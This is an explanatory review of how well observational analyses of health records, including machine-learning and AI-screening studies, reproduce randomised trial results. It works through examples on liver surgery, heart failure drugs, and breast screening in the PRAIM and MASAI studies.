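No trial appears to have tested the OVISS rule, but the Cleveland Clinic has designed a 300-patient pilot that shows how one might work. Doctors receive prompts in the Epic record system to start vasopressin at either a lower or a higher dose of norepinephrine, and each patient is randomly assigned to one of the two, according to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*. Veeva's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the lower range as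 10 to 20 micrograms per minute and the higher as 20 to 35. For an 80-kilogram patient, the median doses in OVISS come to 16 micrograms per minute for the rule and 30 for doctors, so the pilot compares similar doses. A trial of the rule could use the same system, with the rule triggering the prompt.

### Choosing between two liver operations

Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning–Based Selection of Resection vs Transplant and Survival in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, used a Korean cancer register to compare two treatments for early liver cancer: cutting out the tumour (resection) and replacing the liver (transplant). Doctors make this choice only once for each patient. The register held 3,915 such patients, of whom 3,619 had a resection and 296 a transplant.

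The team trained one model on the transplant patients and another on the resection patients. Each estimates the risk of death within three years from 30 variables, such as tumour size and liver function. The AUC was 0.82 for the transplant model and 0.79 for the resection model. The recommended operation is the one with the lower predicted risk, which was resection for 221 of the 296 transplant patients and a transplant for 701 of the 3,619 resection patients.

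Kim and colleagues then compared predicted survival under the recommended operation with observed survival. The simulated death rate was 54% lower (hazard ratio 0.46, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.50), and 51% lower among the resection patients alone.

A gain that large is hard to believe. Following the model would have changed the operation for only 19% of the resection patients. The other 81% had already received the recommended operation, so their survival would have been the same. To halve the group's death rate, the 19% would have had to account for about half of its deaths, and transplants would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. Much of the apparent gain probably comes from comparing predictions with real outcomes.

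Choosing the lower of two predictions can also make the risk appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose every patient has a 30% risk of death with either operation, and each model independently predicts 20% or 40% with equal probability. The lower prediction is 20% for three-quarters of patients and 40% for the rest, which averages 25%. The simulation would show the risk falling from 30% to 25%, although the choice of operation makes no difference.

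The simulation also assumes that transplant patients would have fared like resection patients with the same recorded characteristics. Surgeons usually reserve resection for people whose liver works well enough to cope with losing a part. Hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, affected 20 of the 296 transplant patients but only 10 of the 3,619 resection patients, so the predicted risk after resection for someone with this condition is mostly extrapolation. The transplant model has a similar problem with tumours that have grown into the portal vein, which doctors usually treat as a reason not to transplant. Of the patients for whom the models predicted a better outcome with a transplant, 14% had such tumours, compared with 4% of the others.

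A comparison of real rather than simulated survival offers better support for the models. Among 180 patients whose predicted risk was high after resection but low after a transplant, the 21 who had transplants died at about an eighth of the rate of the 159 who had resections (hazard ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). At a separate hospital in Seoul, the hazard ratio for such patients was 0.29 (0.08 to 0.97). However, the groups are small, and surgeons chose which operation each patient received. Kim and colleagues call for randomised trials in patients for whom the choice is uncertain.

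The simulation also assumes a new liver is available to everyone who would benefit. Most transplants at the Seoul hospital came from living donors, so a patient needs a suitable and willing donor. Kim and colleagues suggest that following the model might reduce the number of transplants. The number would fall from 314 to 127 at the Seoul hospital but rise from 296 to 776 among the patients in the national register.

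## Heart failure drug studies checked against randomised trials

The vasopressin rule has not been tested in a trial, so nobody can say how far off the estimates from past records were. Trials have already measured the effects of some older drugs, so researchers can check whether an analysis of records gives the same answer. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for two heart failure drugs in *Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure*. They tried four ways of removing confounding, including one based on deep learning, and none reproduced the trial result for either drug.

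The study used target trial emulation, which means imitating the protocol of a randomised trial item by item with existing data.

### Hormone therapy and the items of a protocol

Large observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after the menopause had less coronary heart disease. The Women's Health Initiative, an American research programme, then randomly assigned women to hormones or a placebo and found more heart disease in the hormone group, as *Probing the Pre-diagnostic Phase of Parkinson's Disease in Population-Based Studies* recounts. In 2008, researchers re-analysed observational data on hormones as though they came from a trial. According to *Target Trial Emulation*, this was the first target trial emulation, although the term dates only from 2016. The table shows a simplified hormone trial and its emulation.

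| Item | Randomised trial | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women past the menopause who have not recently taken hormones | The same, using only earlier entries in the records |
| Treatments | Hormones or a placebo | Starting hormones or not starting them |
| Assignment | By chance | By women and their doctors, with adjustment for recorded differences |
| Start of follow-up | Day of randomisation | Day on which an eligible woman starts or does not start |
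| Outcome | Heart disease confirmed by trial staff | Heart disease in hospital and death records |
| Estimand | Effect of assignment to hormones over a set period | Effect of starting hormones over the same period, even if some women stop |
| Analysis | Compare the groups as assigned | Compare the groups after adjustment |

With good records, researchers can copy most of these items fairly closely, but not random assignment. They therefore have to assume that they have measured every important confounder.

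The early hormone studies had problems with other items too. The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones, and at first hormones looked protective in this group too. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* that many of the users had started hormones before they joined the study. Women who had a heart attack or stroke soon after starting were less likely to join, so the study missed much of the early harm. An emulation avoids this by starting follow-up at the first prescription. The 2008 re-analysis traced most of the disagreement with the trial to time since menopause and length of follow-up.

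A woman who never starts hormones has many possible first days of follow-up, whereas the choice is obvious for a woman who does start. Researchers often solve this by emulating a new trial every month. A woman who starts hormones in June is then in the comparison group for the January to May trials and in the hormone group for the June trial. *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a Swedish register study, combined 138 such trials because the first had only 331 women starting hormones and eight cardiovascular events.

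### Immortal time

Starting follow-up at the wrong time can make a useless drug look very effective. Suppose that 1,000 people are diagnosed with heart failure on the same day, and 200 of them die within six months, before doctors prescribe the drug to anyone. Doctors then give it to half of the 800 survivors. The drug has no effect, and 100 of the 400 people in each half die over the next 18 months.

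| Follow-up starts | Took the drug | Deaths | Never took it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At diagnosis | 400 | 100 (25%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |
| At six months | 400 | 100 (25%) | 400 | 100 (25%) |

In the first row, the drug appears to halve the death rate. Patients had to survive six months to get it, so all 200 early deaths are counted in the untreated group. Epidemiologists call those six months immortal time, because nobody who went on to take the drug could have died during them. Adjusting for age or severity at diagnosis would not help, because this bias can arise even if the two groups were identical then.

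Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, cite a review that found immortal time bias in 57% of observational studies. They also describe a Swedish register study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of when to start dialysis. The emulation gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial, whereas conventional analyses with timing errors reversed the association.

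### Two drugs and four methods

Fan and colleagues studied people whose hearts pump out too little blood with each beat. Trials have shown that beta-blockers, which slow the heart, help such patients live longer. Digoxin made no difference to deaths in the one large trial that tested it. A sound method should therefore show fewer deaths with beta-blockers and no difference with digoxin.

The data came from general practices covering about 20% of the UK population and were linked to hospital and death records. The team emulated a trial every month from January 2010 to January 2015. To enter, patients needed a diagnosis, at least a year's registration with their practice and no prescription for the drug in the previous 12 months. For beta-blockers, they also had to be aged between 40 and 80, as in the original trials. The outcome was death from any cause within two years.

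For beta-blockers, 8,076 patients started treatment and 409,254 did not; for digoxin, the figures were 4,377 and 1,673,826. The totals for patients who did not start treatment appear to include the same person once for every monthly trial.

Matching and weighting both use a propensity score, which is a patient's estimated chance of starting the drug, calculated here from 39 characteristics. Matching pairs each starter with a non-starter who has a similar score. Weighting, as in the vasopressin study, gives more influence to people whose treatment was unusual for their score. Targeted learning (targeted maximum likelihood estimation) adds a model of the risk of death and uses the propensity score to correct it. The deep learning method also combines a propensity model with a risk model, but it learns both from each patient's whole record up to the start of follow-up, so researchers don't have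 to choose the characteristics.

The table gives the ratio of deaths with the drug to deaths without it, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 favours the drug.

| | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) |
| No adjustment | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.21) | 2.05 (1.92 to 2.20) |
| Matching | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.13) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.43) |
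| Weighting | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 2.30 (2.04 to 2.60) |
| Targeted learning | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.28 (1.25 to 1.30) |
| Deep learning | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.28) | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.59) |

A doctor who trusted these results would stop prescribing a drug that saves lives. For both drugs, the weighted estimate was further from the trial result than the unadjusted one. The table does not rank the methods fairly, because the last two rows are risk ratios while the other database estimates are hazard ratios, and each method describes a slightly different group of patients. But every method was wrong in the same direction. Targeted learning gave an extremely narrow interval for digoxin that was still far from the trial result.

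### Why the emulations failed

Fan and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to confounding by indication. The original trials compared each drug with a placebo, so the emulations had to compare patients who started a drug with patients who did not. Doctors usually have a reason for starting a heart drug when they do, such as worsening breathlessness, which may also raise the risk of death. The records seldom show how severe the symptoms were. The New York Heart Association grade, which rates how much heart failure limits a patient's activity on a four-step scale, was missing for over 95% of patients, so the researchers left it out. Most patients also had no recorded measurement of how well their heart pumped.

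The available records suggest that the starters were sicker. Of the patients who started digoxin, 87% had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, compared with 34% of the others, and 86% took diuretics, which relieve the build-up of fluid, compared with 61%. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the 39 characteristics they used did not include the time since diagnosis or a recent stay in hospital. A stable patient who has lived for years without a beta-blocker can enter the comparison group month after month, while many starters may only just have fallen ill. The deep learning model could have found clues to both missing characteristics in the records, yet its results were no closer to those of the trials.

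Other explanations seem weaker. Patients in routine care differ from trial patients, and some non-starters probably began the drug later. Both could shrink the benefit of beta-blockers, but neither would easily turn it into harm. Poor adherence also seems unlikely to explain the results, since the typical starter had enough tablets for more than 80% of follow-up days. The apparent harm from digoxin also looks doubtful because the hazard ratio for death was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.07) in DIGIT-HF, a recent trial of the closely related drug digitoxin.

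To find out whether the methods were at fault, the team ran a simulation. They kept real patients' characteristics but invented who received treatment and who died, setting the true ratio at 0.61. Five chronic conditions influenced both treatment and death. The unadjusted ratio was 1.20, and all four methods came close to the true ratio when given all five conditions. When the team withheld two of them, thyroid disease and chronic lung disease, the estimate from weighting rose from 0.61 to 0.78 and the estimate from targeted learning rose from 0.66 to 0.75.

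The deep learning estimate stayed at 0.64 throughout, but this was an easy test because the model's records still included the two conditions, which were hidden only from the other methods. In the real data, some factors, such as how breathless a patient was on the stairs, may not have been recorded at all.

### Emulations that agreed with trials

RCT-DUPLICATE, a much larger project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, had more success. It used American insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials, and Wang and Schneeweiss reported the results in 2023 in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*. The team chose trials that claims data could plausibly imitate, registered each protocol before the analysis and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. Afterwards they divided the emulations into 16 that had copied the trial's design closely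 and 16 that had not.

| | All 32 | Close | Less close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same verdict on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate within the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |

Single studies can have large errors even when the overall correlation is high. On average, the database and trial results hardly differed, but the spread was wide. For a trial with a hazard ratio of 0.80, a database result anywhere between about 0.55 and 1.2 would have been within the usual range. The emulations were also classified as close or less close after the results were known, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the two groups.

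The results were better partly because most of the comparisons had an active comparator, meaning that both groups started a drug. A doctor had just decided that each patient needed treatment, which removes much of the confounding by indication, and follow-up can naturally start at the first prescription. For placebo trials, the team used people starting another drug that should not affect the outcome as the comparison group. In LEADER, a placebo-controlled trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 0.87. The unadjusted ratio in the database was 0.57, and matching brought it to 0.82.

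The stand-in drug has to be well chosen. For three other diabetes trials, the only stand-in the team could find was a much cheaper class of older drugs, whose users probably differed in income and in other ways that claims data barely record. For one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the database analysis gave a hazard ratio of 0.81, compared with 1.00 in the trial itself.

Some of the disagreements arose because the trial and the database answered different questions. In IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, the three-drug inhaler had a ratio of 0.85, compared with 1.13 in the database. Patients had to stop their usual treatment when they joined the trial, so some of those assigned to a two-drug inhaler may have got worse because they lost a third drug that was helping them. Slides from Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) call this design a "take-away-what-works"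 trial. Doctors rarely withdraw treatment this way, so claims data cannot reproduce the effect.

Claims do not record drugs given in hospital, so an emulation misses any early effect there. Some drugs also take years to work, but patients in routine care stop taking them sooner than trial participants do. Heyard and colleagues later found that these two problems, together with stopping usual treatment, explained much of the disagreement in RCT-DUPLICATE.

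Wang and Schneeweiss included one heart failure trial, PARADIGM-HF, which compared a newer drug with an established one. The hazard ratio was 0.80 in the trial and 1.02 in the database study, and the results failed all three of the project's measures of agreement despite the active comparator. The database study's design did not closely match the trial's, so the disagreement does not prove that heart failure is unusually difficult to study this way.

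### Design or confounding?

Wang and colleagues reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs with closely matched designs. They conclude that disagreements come mainly from differences in design rather than an inherent weakness of observational data.

The heart failure study is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Its emulations might well count as close by the review's checklist, since death is reliably recorded and a comparison with untreated patients can count as a moderately good substitute for a placebo. But the checklist doesn't measure how strongly illness influences the decision to treat. The review's statistical model of design features also explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement. Matching the design to the trial prevents some errors,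 but the remaining confounding depends on the disease, the drug and the records.

Published comparisons may also overstate how well emulations agree with trials. Every emulation in the review appeared after the trial it imitated, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Researchers who know the trial's result may stop adjusting their analysis when they match it, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review of routine-data studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to exaggerate the benefits of treatment considerably.

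RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before they were known, and both predictions agreed with the trials. For CAROLINA, the database ratio was 0.91 and the trial ratio was 0.98. The other agreement is weaker evidence because the trial's confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have fallen inside it.

Comparing an emulation with a known result is most useful as a first step. Researchers can emulate an existing trial and, if the results agree, apply the same design to people the trial left out, such as pregnant women or the very old. The heart failure emulations would have failed this check before anyone used them to advise new patients.

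### What flexible models add

Flexible models can handle hundreds of characteristics, including images and doctors' notes, and can learn relationships that are not straight lines. Many current methods are "doubly robust", which means that they combine a model of the outcome with a model of treatment and give the right answer if either is correct. One common version is

effect = average of [m₁(X) − m₀(X) + A(Y − m₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − A)(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − e(X))]

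Here m₁(X) and m₀(X) are a patient's predicted risks with and without treatment, e(X) is the propensity score, Y is the outcome and A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The last two terms correct errors in the predictions.

In the earlier example of a hospital that treats mainly severe patients, treatment lowers the death rate by 7.5 percentage points, but an outcome model that ignores severity estimates that treatment raises it by 9 points (25% against 16%). If the treatment model uses severity, its scores are 80% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones. The two corrections are then −7.5 and −9 points, which gives the correct estimate of 9 − 7.5 − 9 = −7.5. If severity is missing from the records, every patient's score is 50%, both corrections are zero and the estimate remains a 9-point increase in the death rate.

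In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices matter in real data by varying one part of an analysis at a time. They studied whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to ordinary intravenous fluids helps patients with sepsis. Pooled trials had found no clear effect on deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The team used records of 18,421 intensive-care patients in Boston, of whom 3,559 received albumin within 24 hours.

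Allowing more than 24 hours for albumin to start made the treatment look markedly better, because patients had to survive long enough to receive it. Leaving out laboratory and other biological measurements caused a sizeable error, but leaving out other drugs made little difference. Random forests gave results closer to those of the trials than logistic regression did, and the team considered them most reliable when used within a doubly robust method. Using a more flexible model helped, but no more than a sound design and a good choice of confounders.

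This analysis may have done better than the heart failure study because intensive-care records contain far more about a patient's condition than general practice records. Errors in opposite directions could also have partly cancelled out by luck, since patients given albumin had more organ failure but fewer of them were emergency admissions (31%, compared with 57% of the others).

The same models can estimate how an effect varies between patients, written as E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]. In the Boston data, albumin seemed to help people over 60, men and patients with septic shock. One trial had also found a benefit in septic shock, which makes that result more credible. Agreement with trials on the average effect does not validate the results for men and people over 60. Even if albumin had no effect on anyone, confounding could make it look helpful in men and harmful in women, and the two errors could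 cancel to give the correct average of zero.

### What flexible models can hide

Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* that flexible models can make broken assumptions harder to notice. Very accurate prediction of who gets treated can be a sign of poor overlap between treated and untreated patients. In the heart failure study, the deep learning scores separated starters from non-starters more sharply than the ordinary scores did, but they did not bring the estimates closer to the drugs' true effect.

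Including every variable can also mislead if some are consequences of the treatment, so Tjandra and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of causes with clinicians before choosing variables. They warn about methods that fit one model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, as the Korean study of liver operations did, because an error in either model's prediction carries over into the estimated treatment effect.

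The usual accuracy tests cannot check treatment effects, so researchers can instead add an invented treatment with no effect to the data and see whether the method finds none. This can expose a faulty method, but it cannot reveal a confounder the researchers don't know about, because they decide what influences the invented treatment. Tjandra and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the results as hypotheses for trials to test.

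In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) propose a more cautious way to use the estimates. Researchers assume some amount of hidden confounding, much as in an E-value calculation, and work out the range of effects the drug might have on each patient. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system makes no recommendation. This protects patients only if the assumed amount is large enough, which researchers cannot determine from the data.

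### Searching for the missing confounder

Negative controls sometimes reveal confounding that researchers cannot measure. A negative control is an outcome that the treatment should not affect, or a treatment, such as digoxin in the heart failure study, that should not affect the outcome. If an effect appears anyway, it is a sign of bias. Demirel and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 vaccines in which researchers used negative controls to better choose which characteristics to adjust for.

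RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 control outcomes, some with no expected effect and others with a known one, and 83% came out as expected. But the checks did not reliably identify the bad emulations. The PARADIGM-HF emulation correctly found no clear difference in major bleeding but did not reproduce the trial result. Of the six emulations with an unexpected control result, five agreed well with their trials. A control outcome is informative only if it is influenced by the same hidden factors as the main outcome. Breathlessness, for example, may strongly predict death but only weakly predict bleeding.

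Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, suggest finding confounders by asking the doctors who made the treatment decisions, since anything that confounds a decision must have been known in some form to the person who made it. Few doctors could list every such factor from memory, so the researchers would show them pairs of patients who look alike in the records, one treated and one not, and ask why the decisions differed. A pair in which the untreated patient looks sicker can be even more informative, because the recorded data cannot explain the choice.

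In their example, mechanical ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it, after adjustment for recorded characteristics in three intensive-care databases. Specialists would find this very hard to believe. The team used clinical notes as a substitute for interviewing doctors. They matched 2,000 pairs and trained a language model to predict ventilation from the notes and other data. They then deleted one medical term at a time from the ventilated patient's notes. A term became a candidate confounder if deleting it lowered the predicted chance of ventilation by more than one percentage point.

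Of the 20 most frequent candidates, 17 were clinically plausible, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Adjusting for them did not significantly change the estimate, and ventilation still looked harmful. The researchers suspect the notes were too incomplete, since even highly relevant conditions appeared for only a minority of patients. Real interviews with doctors might work better, although doctors cannot always explain their decisions. A correct answer could show hospitals what to start recording, but it would not fill the gaps in old records.

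### The TARGET statement

Readers can judge an emulation only if they know what trial the researchers tried to imitate and where they had to compromise. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 200 emulation studies in which more than 40% did not fully report this information. The TARGET statement, published in 2025, is a reporting guideline for such studies.

*Combination finerenone and empagliflozin for chronic kidney disease with type 2 diabetes*, for example, follows TARGET. A table lists each item of the target trial beside its counterpart in Chinese hospital records, and two diagrams show the assumed causes and the start of follow-up. The target trial requires patients to have taken the highest dose they can tolerate of certain blood pressure drugs for at least a month. The emulation relies on consecutive prescriptions, and readers can easily see that these do not show whether a patient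 could have tolerated a higher dose.

TARGET covers reporting, so a study can follow it and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues followed it when specifying their protocol, and readers can see exactly which patients they compared and that the symptom grade was missing. Wang and colleagues found no link between a study's use of earlier reporting guidelines and its agreement with trials.

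## AI in breast screening, with and without randomisation

The heart failure emulations failed largely because the records did not show why doctors started a drug. Researchers who study an AI tool in routine care face a similar problem when doctors have reasons for using it in some cases and not others. In PRAIM, a large German study of breast screening, the researchers found one of those reasons and tried to correct for it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, a computer randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

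In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they suspect cancer, they may discuss the case with colleagues before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choice

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could read each mammogram in their usual software or in an AI viewer made by the Berlin company Vara, where some of the researchers worked. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. At least one of them used the AI viewer for 260,739 women, and neither did for the other 201,079.

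The AI tagged the least suspicious mammograms, 57% of the total, as "normal". If a radiologist saw nothing wrong in a mammogram that the AI rated as highly suspicious, a safety net in the viewing software marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

The "normal" tag appeared in the work list before radiologists chose a viewer. Some of them read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts at once for much of the study, and because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when everyone had marked them in the same software. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit while they were still collecting data, and had to change their analysis plan. The table, calculated from their published counts, shows cancers found, with rates per 1,000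 women in brackets.

| | Women, with AI | Cancers | Women, without AI | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged normal | 154,891 | 20 (0.1) | 107,164 | 25 (0.2) |
| Not tagged normal | 105,848 | 1,659 (15.7) | 93,915 | 1,177 (12.5) |
| All | 260,739 | 1,679 (6.4) | 201,079 | 1,202 (6.0) |

In the bottom row, radiologists found 8% more cancers with AI. Among mammograms without the tag, which contained nearly all the cancers, they found 25% more. The overall comparison understates the difference because the AI group contained more low-risk mammograms (59%, compared with 53% in the other group).

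Radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. The tag cannot explain this difference, because the rate was higher with AI among both tagged and untagged mammograms. A likely reason is that radiologists who recall many women used the AI more often. Eisemann and colleagues therefore adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read the mammogram.

### Propensity scores and overlap weights

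Here the propensity score e(x) is the probability that radiologists read a mammogram with AI, given its characteristics x. In PRAIM, x was the tag and the combination of radiologists. The inverse-probability weights from earlier sections are 1/e(x) for mammograms read with AI and 1/(1 − e(x)) for the others. Some radiologists used the AI almost always and others almost never, so the few mammograms for which they departed from their usual practice would have received very large weights.

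Eisemann and colleagues instead used overlap weights, which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, had developed for this situation. Each mammogram's weight is the chance that it would have been read the other way:

w = 1 − e(x) with AI, and w = e(x) without AI

effect = (weighted average outcome with AI) − (weighted average outcome without AI)

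Suppose two pairs of radiologists each read 10,000 mammograms. Pair A recalls many women and uses the AI 90% of the time. Pair B recalls fewer and uses it 50% of the time.

| | With AI | Recalled | Without AI | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9,000 | 450 (5.0%) | 1,000 | 60 (6.0%) |
| Pair B | 5,000 | 140 (2.8%) | 5,000 | 150 (3.0%) |
| All | 14,000 | 590 (4.2%) | 6,000 | 210 (3.5%) |

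Both pairs recall fewer women when they use the AI, yet in the bottom row the AI seems to increase recalls. With overlap weights, each of pair A's mammograms counts as 0.1 if read with AI and 0.9 if read without it, so the weights total 900 with AI and 900 without it. Each of pair B's mammograms counts as 0.5, and the weights total 2,500 with AI and 2,500 without it. The weighted recall rate is 3.4% with AI and 3.8% without it, so it is lower with AI, as it is within each pair.

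Inverse weights would give 3.9% and 4.5%, a larger difference, because they count the two pairs equally. Overlap weights give more weight to pair B, whose mammograms could easily have been read with or without the AI. This makes the estimate more precise, but it applies mainly to radiologists who use the AI some of the time. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking closely at any large gap between the two estimates. In PRAIM, inverse weighting gave similar results once the researchers had excluded extreme scores.

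With overlap weights, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The weighting also changed the apparent rise in recalls to a small and statistically insignificant fall, from 38.3 per 1,000 without AI to 37.4 with it.

### How far to trust the correction

Eisemann and colleagues could adjust for bias better than the heart failure researchers could, because they knew about the radiologists' habit and had a record of the tag that prompted it. But overlap weights balance only the characteristics in the propensity score, and the tag is a crude measure of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Among untagged mammograms, the AI rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the other group. Adjusting for which radiologists read the mammograms may have removed this difference, but some of it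 may remain.

Another odd result is that, after weighting, radiologists found 29% fewer high-grade invasive cancers with AI than without it. The AI is unlikely to have made them miss these tumours, so the difference probably arose by chance or because radiologists preferred their usual software for the most worrying images.

As a check, the team replaced the AI with an imaginary tool that had no effect. The tool's estimated effect was 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%), and the team concluded that no confounding remained. This conclusion is too strong, because the test cannot reveal a habit that the researchers overlooked.

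The safety net provides better evidence. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of its warnings, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the estimated gain of 1.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

### MASAI and assignment by chance

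The MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain that the hospital's image archive assigned each examination at random after staff had taken the mammogram, so the look of the images could not influence which women got AI-supported screening. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so that those who recalled many women would not all read for the same group.

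In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7% that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring mammograms. It failed to analyse 342 examinations, which two radiologists then read in the usual way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group, because moving them could have made the groups differ.

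Screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women with AI and 262 among 52,872 without it, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). There were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without it. Radiologists carried out 44% fewer readings in the AI group, both in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women and in the whole trial.

### Why interval cancers matter

A higher detection rate does not necessarily benefit women. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to needless treatment. Screening helps when it finds a dangerous cancer early enough to improve treatment, so researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due. These make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection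 of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. If AI finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between screenings.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The Lancet's press text, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), nevertheless states that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%.

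The trial's main aim was only to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, which it narrowly did. This result is useful for a programme short of radiologists, which could halve much of its reading without making screening much worse. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction in interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). The difference was statistically significant, but most of it reflects the extra cancers found at screening, which the detection result already counts. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 78.4% (338 of 431).

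Randomisation should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. Screening found 76 more, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, some may never have caused harm, and others may be due to chance.

The types of cancer offer some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. AI did not increase the number of low-grade tumours of the most common in situ type. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers that the extra cancers suggest a genuine benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But small tumours would be expected in either case, and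 the number of cancers at stage 2 or above was almost the same in both groups (73 and 76). The next screening round should be more informative, because if AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time.

### What the two designs support

| Per 1,000 women, with AI and without | PRAIM (weighted) | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
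| In situ cancers among these | 1.4 and 0.8 | 1.3 and 0.9 |
| Women recalled | 37.4 and 38.3 | 20.9 and 19.4 |
| Interval cancers | Not reported | 1.55 and 1.76 |

In both studies, radiologists found more cancers with AI without a clear rise in recalls. The MASAI trial makes PRAIM's detection result more believable, although the AI products and workflows differed. In situ cancers made up more than half of the extra cancers found in PRAIM but less than a third in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM.

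Only the trial supports the claim that AI can save radiologists work without reducing detection. In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every mammogram. They spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning, but easy images probably take less time anyway. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that skipping the mammograms tagged normal would cut readings by 57% and preserve nearly all of the gain in detection, although no radiologist worked that way during the study.

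Only MASAI has results for interval cancers so far, because PRAIM's researchers had not yet followed the women for long enough. When they have, they will have to rely on the same weights. If women with suspicious mammograms were still more common in the group without AI after weighting, that group could have more interval cancers even if the AI did nothing.

The MASAI trial took place in one country, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and its researchers did not record ethnicity. It has not shown whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. The trial also tested the AI's marks, its scores and the instruction to recall most women with extremely high scores together, so it cannot separate their effects.

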